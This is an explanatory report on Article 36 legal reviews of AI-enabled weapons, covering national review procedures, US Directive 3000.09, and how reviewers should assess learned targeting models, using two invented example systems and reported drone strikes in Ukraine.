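# What Legal Weapons Reviews Need to Know About AI-Enabled Systems

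## What a legal weapons review is and why learned models make it harder

A legal weapons review is a state's determination of whether it could lawfully use a new weapon in war. Lawyers also call it an Article 36 review, because it is required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The reviewer may be one official, a commander with a legal adviser, or a standing committee, with advice from engineers and other specialists. Most of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties may fight an armed conflict, applies only once a conflict has begun. Article 36 also applies in peacetime, when the weapon may still be a research contract or an item on a purchasing list, so the reviewer has to judge what a weapon will do before the state's own forces have used it. This is hard even for an artillery shell, and harder when the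 weapon's behaviour comes from a learned model, which is software that acquires its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

### The duty and the states it binds

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would forbid some or all uses of the weapon. If every use would be unlawful, the state may not field the weapon. If only some uses would be, the state may field it with restrictions, as the international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use (the tasks, targets and conditions for which the state intends it), not its possible misuse.

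Buchan finds a duty of review as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. A century later, some governments drafting the Protocol proposed a special international mechanism to assess new weapons. The proposal failed to win wide support and the task fell to each state, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The experts who met before the negotiations considered laser beams, infrasound and "geophysical" warfare, and also an automated battlefield "in which the soldier plays an increasingly less important role". At a 2016 United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, some delegations still doubted the value of national reviews without common international standards, as Natalia Jevglevskaja records in *International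 Law and Weapons Review*.

When Jevglevskaja wrote, the Protocol bound 174 states. The twenty-two non-parties included the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Russia and Ukraine are parties. Far fewer states carry out reviews. Jevglevskaja counted at least twenty with a process in place, while Buchan cites an estimate of fewer than twenty.

A state outside the Protocol owes the duty only if the duty has another legal basis. One possible basis is customary law, which arises when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. International courts have sometimes accepted that very broad participation in a treaty can create a parallel customary rule. The argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat the same duty, as the 1868 and 1977 texts do on Buchan's reading. But once nearly every state has joined a treaty, hardly any remain outside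 it whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox.

Buchan sees two problems with the claim that customary law requires weapons reviews. First, most parties to the Protocol probably do not review their weapons, so the practice is much less common than the number of ratifications suggests. Second, among non-parties, whose conduct should carry particular weight, he finds that only the United States and Israel conduct reviews, and neither accepts a legal duty to do so. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and has declared that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel says only that reviews are the best way for a state to keep its means of warfare lawful. A customary rule requires both conduct and a sense of legal obligation, so the claim looks weak on this evidence, although Buchan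 himself only calls the question difficult.

The other possible source of the duty is Article 1 common to all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, took the view in 2019 that this article requires states to review new weapons. The reasoning is that a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it gives its troops weapons that nobody has checked against it. The ICRC's *Legal review of weapons and IHL*, a short public statement, likewise addresses states in general and not just parties to the Protocol, though it uses "should" rather than "must".

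Buchan accepts the argument but thinks it yields a smaller duty than Article 36 does. Common Article 1 requires a check before a weapon is fielded, and only against humanitarian law. The Article 36 duty starts when a state begins to study the weapon and covers every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Using Jevglevskaja's word, he calls the suggestion that the two duties are identical "fallacious". Common Article 1 is therefore the firmer legal basis for reviewing an American or Israeli system, but it supports a later and narrower review than the one a party to the Protocol owes.

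### The rules a weapon has to satisfy

A reviewer first looks for a specific ban on the weapon. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, for example, and another treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. Jevglevskaja points out that most weapons that states hold fall under no such ban, so the reviewer can apply only general and rather abstract rules to them.

Two of these rules concern the weapon itself. States may not use a weapon of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants beyond what any military purpose calls for. Nor may they use an inherently indiscriminate weapon, one that its users cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot contain. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War is a fair example, since it could hit a city but not a chosen building inside it. Even these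 rules can lead to a conditional approval. The rule on unnecessary suffering protects people, not equipment, so according to Buchan a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against structures or vehicles with nobody in or near them.

Whether an attack complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions depends on its circumstances. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears a rustle. Her attack is probably indiscriminate if she knows nothing else, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence has warned of an ambush from that wood. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with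 the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm even when that harm would not be excessive, for instance by waiting until fewer people are nearby or choosing a smaller munition.

Commanders normally apply these principles on the spot, because they depend on facts that no ministry has in advance, such as who is in a building that night or how militarily valuable the target is that week. A reviewer cannot settle such questions, but can ask whether the weapon makes the principles harder to follow and attach conditions to the approval. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. In that case, the reviewer would produce a checklist to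 keep commanders from deploying the vehicle in conditions where it performs badly.

Autonomy changes this division of labour between reviewer and commander. A soldier with a rifle distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones, so the reviewer mainly needs to know that the rifle shoots where the soldier points it. When software selects the target, part of that distinction depends on methods that developers fixed well before the battle, and somebody has to examine those methods beforehand. The Lieber Institute post therefore lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that military AI makes relevant to a review. Applying the ban on indiscriminate weapons also changes, because whether users can aim the weapon now depends partly on how the software behaves. The rule on unnecessary suffering applies much as before, because a warhead wounds in the same way however the target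 was selected.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reviewer must also apply the Martens Clause, a treaty passage that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers the case. If it were a separate test, the clause would weigh heavily against weapons that select human targets. Buchan thinks state practice supports using it more modestly, to help interpret the other rules.

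### Why a specification does not settle what a learned model will do

A simple impact fuse contains a striker, a spring and a detonator. An engineer who knows from the design how stiff the spring is and how heavy the striker is can use ordinary mechanics to calculate how abruptly the shell must stop for the fuse to fire. Tests check the calculation and the workmanship. If a reviewer asks what happens when the shell lands in snow, the engineer can give an answer and explain the reasons for it.

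A learned model does not come with a drawing of that kind. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it, often millions or billions. Write the function as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is an input, such as the pixels of a camera image, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable values together. To train a classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories), developers collect examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a training program adjusts $\theta$ to make the average error small:

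$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for one example is from the right label. Nobody writes down what an armoured vehicle looks like, and the formula covers only the $n$ examples. Different values of $\theta$ can fit those examples about equally well but give different outputs on new ones. The model's output for an image unlike any of the examples depends on which regularities it picked up in training, which might be the outline of a turret or the churned mud around most of the vehicles in the photographs. A specification can state the task and the required accuracy, but it describes what the developers wanted rather than what the model learned.

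The developer of such a model can inspect every value in $\theta$ and compute the exact output for any single input, so the common term "black box" is slightly misleading. But the developer has no short description, like the one mechanics provides for the fuse, that covers inputs nobody has tried.

Goussac and Liivoja write that a review requires a full understanding of the capability, including the ability to foresee its effects in normal or expected circumstances of use. They argue that without an explanation of how a system gets from input to output, it may be difficult or even impossible to judge its reliability and foresee the consequences of its use. Buchan similarly argues that even if a system has an excellent test record of telling combatants from civilians, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" if there is no technical account of why it succeeds. This is somewhat overstated,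 because a long run of correct answers under realistic trial conditions is good evidence of how the system performs in those conditions. But if the conditions change, the record alone gives no reason to expect the run to continue.

Buchan adds other reasons why a model may behave in ways that the people who approved it did not expect. Its training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic, and so may not cover situations that arise in the field. Some systems keep learning after deployment. An enemy can also attack the model by tampering with the software or changing the appearance of things in front of the sensor. Buchan's example is a school bus altered so that the system identifies it as a military transport.

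He concludes that the burden is on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or refuse approval. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, is less satisfied with existing law. He argues that nobody can fully predict or explain these systems' choices ahead of time, and he takes the law to require exactly that. He wants a new treaty, with duties for states and liability for manufacturers. Full prediction seems a stricter standard than the rule on precautions, which he cites for it. On Buchan's account, that rule requires commanders to do what is feasible. Artillery crews do not know exactly where each shell will land either, but they know roughly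 how far it may stray. A reviewer can fairly ask whether anyone can give a comparable figure for a learned model.

### Two example systems, and the reports from Ukraine

Two invented systems illustrate the difficulty. System A is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. An officer sets the area and a time limit and launches it. Its camera then feeds images to a trained classifier, which scores how likely each object is to be an armoured vehicle. When a score passes a set threshold, the munition dives. System A is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Distinction can still fail, even though the system's task is narrow and few civilians own armoured vehicles. An armoured ambulance is not a lawful target, and neither is a tank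 whose crew is surrendering, but a classifier that has learned only the shape of the vehicle will score them like any other armoured vehicle.

System B is built on a language model, a learned model trained on huge quantities of text that produces text in reply to a request. It takes in intercepted messages, patrol reports and descriptions of imagery, and returns a list of recommended targets with a written justification for each. An officer reads the list and decides, so System B is a decision-support system and never fires anything itself. A false entry causes harm only if somebody accepts it, so a reviewer needs to know about the officers as well as the model. System B can also make a far wider range of errors than a system that outputs a score, because its output is free text.

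Whether Article 36 covers System B depends on how "means" is defined. Buchan's definition includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He applies it to three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas from 2023: Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. He counts all three as means of warfare even though people make the final targeting decisions, and he thinks reviewers of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders that striking people at home risks excessive civilian harm. Under his definition, System B is also a means of warfare, but a tool that only helped a ship navigate would not be. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review System B.

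Weapons resembling System A have reached the war in Ukraine, though the public evidence is uneven. The better-documented case is a Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which *The New York Times* reported in August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to a particular station and left the final selection to software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks; the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, explains why the drones were considered autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, none in the group of about six was transmitting, and Ukrainian experts found a minicomputer holding terrain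 images and code that showed which kinds of target to attack. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. However, the account rests on Ukrainian officials and specialists. They showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, as Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an earlier Ukrainian test, around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim,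 which conflicts with Ukraine's official policy. The deaths were inferred from reconnaissance drones that people flew over the area afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats both incidents as settled fact. The evidence is fairly good that Russia has flown drones at Zaporizhzhia with target-recognition software and no link to an operator. It is weaker on what the fatal drone did in its last seconds, and weakest for the 2024 test, which rests on the account of one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy.

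## How states carry out reviews

Article 36 specifies what a state must determine about a new weapon but leaves the procedure to the state. Buchan notes that the ICRC's commentators took the article to imply a duty to set up some internal procedure. The procedure a state chooses affects what evidence about a learned model reaches the reviewer and whether System B, the language model that recommends targets to an officer, is reviewed at all.

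### What governments have disclosed

Nobody knows exactly how many states review their weapons. Jevglevskaja gives a figure of at least twenty, while Buchan's 2026 analysis gives fewer than twenty, a figure taken from a 2019 article. The Protocol does not require states to announce that they have a review procedure or to publish their reviews, so a count can miss states that review in private and include states whose committees seldom meet.

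Much of the public detail comes from a questionnaire that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent to national authorities. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) contains the answers of nine states: the United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and six other European countries (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland). These are governments' own accounts of their practice as of December 2017, and some arrangements have probably changed since. Australia and Israel also review weapons but are not included.

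Governments have since compared their approaches to the legal review of autonomous weapons at three expert meetings, which Australia convened in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the report of the Geneva meeting, government experts spent the first day presenting how their states review autonomous and AI-enabled capabilities. Participants in the 2024 meeting also discussed elements of good practice, which the organisers handled separately from that meeting's report. A shared text on good practice could help states that already review weapons to converge on a method, but it would do less to bring about reviews in the larger number of states that do not conduct them.

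Governments voluntarily share mostly procedural information about their reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon system.

### From the request to the file

If the Dutch army wants to buy System A, the loitering munition that dives on whatever its classifier scores as an armoured vehicle, procurement staff send a request by email or internal memorandum to the secretary of an advisory commission that the minister of defence set up in 1978. A working group chaired by the ministry's deputy director of legal affairs then investigates and drafts an opinion. Its members come from the policy, planning, equipment and medical branches and from each of the armed services. The commission, chaired by the Chief of Defence, adopts the opinion by consensus,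 and the minister makes the final decision. This description of the process comes from Boulanin and Verbruggen.

In the Netherlands, a review begins when whoever wants the weapon requests a review, whereas Swedish agencies must report all their weapon projects to the reviewing body. In Norway, the documents submitted to the ministry for a project's approval must show that the project has been assessed under international law, unless it obviously falls outside Article 36. In Belgium, the programme's manager notifies the head of the ministry's legal department, who can end the process by finding that the device is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. This finding is a formality for a munition, but it may be the most important decision in the process for software like System B, because the commission never sees the file if the department head decides that the software falls outside those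 categories.

Most of the committees include lawyers, officers, procurement staff and doctors. Belgium's six permanent members include a military doctor, whose expertise suits the committee's customary work of assessing how projectiles injure people. No committee in the SIPRI survey reserved a permanent seat for a software specialist, though most could call in outside experts. In Britain, before the military lawyers sign their advice, the experts they consulted must confirm that the information in it is correct, and another lawyer then checks the advice. The experts' confirmation is a useful safeguard when reviewing a learned model, because a lawyer summarising a test report can easily shorten "94 per cent accurate on daytime desert footage" to "accurate".

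Buchan argues that reviewers must understand a system's training, test results and technical specification well enough to judge its legality, though they do not have to be engineers. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could do this for many AI-enabled systems, because they may lack both the knowledge and a way to reach people who have it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano are more open to reviews close to operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), they point out that Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning and suggest that the same arrangement could be useful for AI.

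Whether to review a system centrally or leave the review to commanders probably depends on how many units will use it. Developers often tailor a cyber tool to one operation, and the lawyer advising on that operation knows the target and its surroundings. Many units would receive identical copies of System A, so leaving the review to commanders would mean repeating the same technical inquiry in places poorly equipped for it. A central review makes more sense for System A, though commanders would still need to take precautions in each attack. System B is closer to the cyber case when a headquarters adapts it to the databases and message traffic of one campaign.

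The reviewer then needs a file on the weapon, and Germany gave SIPRI the most specific list of what that file should contain. Project staff should normally supply a complete technical description that covers the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. They also describe its effects on the natural environment and, where relevant, add medical opinions on what it does to the human body.

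The Dutch authorities, by contrast, do not usually consider reliability part of the legal review, because procurement staff already examine it closely for the sake of soldiers' safety and the budget. This division of labour is sensible for a rifle, since one that jams endangers the soldier holding it but raises few questions under humanitarian law. In System A, however, engineers' measure of reliability includes how often the classifier mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle, and a review without that figure would miss most of what matters for distinction. Dutch reviewers already consider problems with a weapon's targeting and can take reliability data into account if somebody provides them, so they could ask for the figure without changing their rules.

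Much of the technical information comes from the manufacturer, and reviewers differ in how far they trust it. The Dutch commission may accept a company's technical specifications, depending on the weapon and the commission's experience with the company, but it never accepts a company's assurance that its product is lawful. If the commission wants further tests, it can ask the service buying the weapon to run them, set requirements for tests by the producer, or turn to a scientific institute. It gives weight to a foreign government's legal assessment when that government substantiates it or has earned trust in earlier dealings. Sweden's delegation relies on the requesting authority to arrange proper tests, but may ask for more if the results do not meet scientific criteria or are hard to interpret.

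Belgium has turned test results into rules for users. Specialists at its military academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and built numerical models of the impact. The commission used these studies to suggest ways of using the weapons lawfully, including guidelines on safe distances. For System A, a comparable result might be a list of altitudes, light conditions and types of terrain in which the classifier's error rate stays below a stated limit.

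### When reviewers report and what they can conclude

The nine governments described the following arrangements to Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017.

| State | Who reviews | When | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission of six ministry lawyers, advisers and a doctor | After early notice from the programme's manager | Advice to the Chief of Defence, usually followed |
| Germany | Steering group drawn from the ministry's directorates, led by its lawyers | At the earliest stage, in phases for complex projects | Legal assessment, binding unless overruled |
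| Netherlands | Working group, then a commission | When a service asks to buy or introduce a weapon | Minister's decision, binding on the armed forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | As soon as the weapon is under consideration, trials included | Binding, with no appeal |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with a committee for difficult cases | Usually in the concept or study phase | Committee's advice, which ministers or the Chief of Defence may set aside |
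| Sweden | Independent delegation whose members the government chooses | On request, preferably early | Not legally binding; the requesting authority may appeal to the government |
| Switzerland | The ministry's law of armed conflict section | From the drafting of specifications to the final purchase | No purchase without confirmation of legality |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the three services | Varies; may last as long as development | Written legal advice |
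| United States | Authorised attorney, usually in the service acquiring the weapon | No stage fixed by general policy | Legal opinion |

In Switzerland, lawyers examine a weapon's specifications while planners are drafting them, may look again once the ministry has chosen a model or manufacturer, and must confirm that the weapon is lawful before the ministry buys it. Starting early saves money because designers can still change the product. It also lets reviewers influence a project without issuing a formal ruling. The Dutch authorities tell a service early on if the answer is going to be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else, which makes the number of formal refusals a poor measure of how often reviewers object.

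Lawyers can learn less from an early review of System A than from one of a shell, because the developers may not have trained the classifier yet. Before training, the lawyers can consider the task of striking armoured vehicles inside an area chosen by an officer, and can say what evidence they will want later, but they cannot assess what the model will learn. At least one review therefore has to come after training, and later changes to the model may call for another.

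Vestner and Borgesano think a state buying software from abroad should review it while considering the offer. The buyer still has its own duty to review the software even if the seller's government has already done so. They also think a state should review software made for civilian purposes when it acquires that software for use in conflict. This would cover an army that builds System B on a commercial language model, if System B falls within the scope of review.

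The Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can speed up a review when the need is urgent. In Belgium, legal advisers can assess a weapon themselves if the commission cannot meet in time, for example when a force in the field needs to use another state's weapons or ammunition. A quick review may be safe for a familiar type of ammunition, because much is already known about it, but is harder to justify for a newly trained classifier with only a short test record.

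Reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and conditional approval seems to be the most common outcome. Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, and may include a date for another review. If Sweden's delegation finds a project unlawful, it encourages the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use.

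Germany reaches a conclusive legal answer in only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans a weapon outright. Otherwise, the steering group provides criteria for deciding whether to buy the weapon, or a basis for the rules on its use. It mainly asks whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully in a broad enough range of meaningful operations. System A might pass this test if its classifier works well over open country during a battle between armoured forces, even if it makes too many errors to be used near towns. If the classifier worked only at noon in clear weather over empty desert, the ministry would have little reason to buy the system, even though soldiers could still use it lawfully in those conditions.

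Conditions protect civilians only if they reach the people who use the weapon. Buchan describes the review as a "dyadic process" that should help commanders use complex technology lawfully. In the United States, attorneys who review weapons generally cannot impose conditions on their own authority. They can advise that the force needs training, doctrine or rules of engagement, which other officials issue through separate procedures. An American attorney who concluded that System A was unsafe near towns would depend on those officials to restrict its use there in crews' orders.

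### Two kinds of review in the United States

The United States has required legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed. The Army, Navy and Air Force each conduct reviews under their own regulations, and a service that wants a weapon another service has already reviewed must still obtain its own review.

Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the attorney checks the weapon against specific bans and the general rules on superfluous injury and indiscriminate weapons. If it passes, the attorney also looks for legal restrictions specific to that type of weapon. In the American view, targeting questions generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because their answers depend on the facts of a particular operation. This leaves a gap for System A. A system whose classifier mistakes one lorry in twenty for an armoured vehicle could still be aimed at military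 objectives well enough to fall outside the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, even though that error rate is among the first things a commander would want to know.

The Pentagon handles much of this technical question in a separate policy review under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive aims, among other things, to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Under the original 2012 version, the under secretaries responsible for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain systems before formal development began and again before forces fielded them. The 2023 version keeps both approval points. It exempts some systems from these approvals, including certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks.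 System A would not qualify for that exemption, since it searches for targets to attack and nobody supervises it after launch.

The two approval points suit a learned model rather well, because officials can examine the task and the test plan at the first, and the trained model and its results at the second. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive also covers autonomous weapons that contain no learned model. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that not all autonomous weapon systems would incorporate AI.

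The rules are now under revision. The 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described American policy. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

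Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks. He also drew attention to the memorandum's aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. These aims increase the number of systems likely to reach reviewers at short notice after training that the military did not control, though they need not weaken the reviews.

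Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can change the process. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing 3000.09 review into law and add criteria for testing. Systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, and keep records of the data and logic behind how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is close to what a reviewer of System A needs to know. But the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, which might make it hard for the office to produce the evidence.

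The defence act for fiscal year 2026, already in force, connects the policy process with legal review more directly. It added provisions on legal reviews to an earlier section about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The United Kingdom also has rules for AI that are separate from its legal reviews. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on how project teams should make AI dependable and apply the ministry's ethical principles. It applies to military AI generally, not only to weapons, so a British version of System B would come under it even if the lawyers who review weapons decided that the system was outside their remit.

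### Which software needs a review

Article 36 applies to weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the Protocol defines none of the three. Germany gave SIPRI the clearest set of definitions. A weapon is an object designed or suitable to kill or injure people, to reduce their ability to attack or defend, or to damage things. A means of warfare is an object that is not a weapon but "directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities". A method of warfare is a plan, concept or doctrine for how a force operates. The word "object" fits software awkwardly, but Germany reviews cyber tools, so it evidently does not treat the word as an obstacle.

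Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, shows how the categories work. A radar tracks an incoming rocket, software calculates where it will land, and the battery launches an interceptor if the rocket threatens a populated or otherwise protected place. The interceptor is a weapon because it destroys an object. Under the German definitions, the radar and the software are at least means of warfare, since they directly influence Israel's ability to defend itself. Whether a reviewer calls the software a means of warfare or a component of a weapon system makes little practical difference, as long as the review includes it.

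The Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender only recommend targets and have no interceptor or warhead attached. Both directly influence a force's ability to attack, so they fit both the German definition of means and Buchan's. A review that looked only for devices that injure or destroy would miss them. Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing the approach states take to cyber weapons, and write that cyber weapons able to inflict harm and destruction require review. If a lawyer applied that test strictly to AI, a program that only recommends targets would probably fall outside it, even though its recommendation may be the reason an attack takes place.

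Of the national rules in the SIPRI survey, Norway's most directly address whether a system like System B needs review. They require authorities to assess both weapons and "systems that support the operative planning processes" under international law, and System B seems to be such a system. The Dutch commission reviews instruments intended to cause harm or damage, which fits System B less well, and the Belgian definition covers things designed to put people or materiel out of action. The three governments gave these different descriptions in response to the same questionnaire about the same treaty article.

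American definitions are the narrowest. According to the Boulanin and Verbruggen survey, the Army limits a weapon system to the weapon and the components that have a "direct injuring or damaging effect". The Navy includes components required for a weapon's operation but excludes the ships and aircraft that launch it. The Air Force definition covers devices designed to kill, injure, damage or incapacitate. None of these fits a program whose only output is a list of recommendations. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such a program either, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, along with unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities.

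Even for System A, the Army's wording could make review of the classifier depend on where it runs. The munition as a whole is a weapon, so the attorney can examine the classifier inside it. Suppose the manufacturer moved the classifier to a computer on the ground, which picked out the vehicle and sent its position to an ordinary missile. The software would do the same task and could make the same mistakes, but an attorney who read the definition literally would review only the missile, because the software would no longer be part of the device that explodes.

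The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed a functional approach that avoids this problem. The reviewer asks what function the software performs and whether the law of armed conflict regulates that function. Identifying a target falls under the rule on distinction, estimating how many civilians an attack would harm falls under the rule on proportionality, and recommending a smaller munition or a later hour falls under the rule on precautions. Under this approach, System A's classifier needs review wherever the manufacturer installs it. The software that keeps System A's motor running at the right speed performs no regulated function, though engineers will still want to test it.

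The functional approach also helps reviewers decide what to examine. If they know that System A's classifier identifies targets, they will ask how well it distinguishes a tank from an armoured ambulance. Knowing only that System A is a weapon would not show them which of its many technical properties bear on the law. The main difficulty is deciding where to stop, since even a weather forecast or a road map can affect a decision about precautions. One workable limit would be to review only software whose output replaces, or strongly guides, a judgement that the law requires of an attacker. An output such as "This man is a fighter" would fall within this limit because it is much of the judgement itself, while a forecast of wind speed would not, because it is an ordinary fact that a commander uses in making the judgement.

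Some American politicians are moving towards a test of this kind. A House subcommittee has proposed wording that covers systems used for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. (Weaponeering means choosing a munition and how to use it to achieve the intended effect on a target.) Gallego likewise asked how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents caused by targeting recommendations as well as by autonomous weapons. The question matters in practice because in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, software built for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme with its own place in the department's plans.

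Bondar and Mande want the directive itself to cover such software. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", but that description is much wider than their definition. System B fits the description because its recommendations can lead to a kill, but it falls outside the definition because it does not engage targets and an officer decides on every one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, on the ground that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help, but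 the Pentagon would still need a separate rule if it wanted to review tools that only recommend targets.

A state could also treat the use of System B as a new method of warfare. If a headquarters adopts a standing procedure in which the model proposes two hundred targets a day and officers have a few minutes to check each one, that procedure is a plan for how the force operates. Reviewing the method would have the advantage of covering the officers and the time they have, as well as the program. Few states seem likely to do this. The Dutch commission had reviewed only one method of warfare by 2017. It leaves decisions in the field to the legal advisers deployed there, and long-term doctrine to a separate process in which ministry lawyers take part. American policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods, although attorneys sometimes advise on them.

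System A therefore needs a review under every definition above, although a literal reading might leave out its classifier if the manufacturer installed it elsewhere. System B is a means of warfare under the German and Buchan definitions, a planning system that Norwegian authorities must assess, and software with a legally regulated function under Copeland's approach. Under the American definitions, it is probably outside the mandatory review. The functional approach seems the best of these tests for learned models, because a false identification can kill the same civilians whether it comes from software inside a munition or from a list on an officer's screen.

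## What a reviewer must know about a weapon's effects

Because Article 36 does not list the facts a reviewer needs, the reviewer has to take each rule that could make a use unlawful and work out what information would show whether the weapon can be used in compliance with it. Much of that information is familiar from older weapons, but how well people must be able to foresee what an autonomous system will do is disputed. Governments argued about this in Geneva until September 2026, in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS).

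### The ICRC's list

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews sorts the information under four headings. The technical description covers the weapon's design, the targets it is meant for and how it destroys or injures. Technical performance covers the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (including failure rates), the area the weapon affects, and whether users can confine its foreseeable effects to the target or control them in time and space. The health heading covers the wounds the weapon causes, the likely death rate and whether field hospitals could treat the injured. The last heading covers damage to the natural environment and how long the damage would last.

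For System A, the loitering munition, a reviewer can fill in the health and environment headings from the warhead alone. Performance is harder to assess because the system selects its own target. A shell's accuracy is measured by the distance between the gunner's aim point and the point of impact. System A might land within a metre of the vehicle it selected, but that vehicle could be an ambulance. The reviewer therefore needs one figure for how accurately the system hits the selected object and another for how often it selects the right one.

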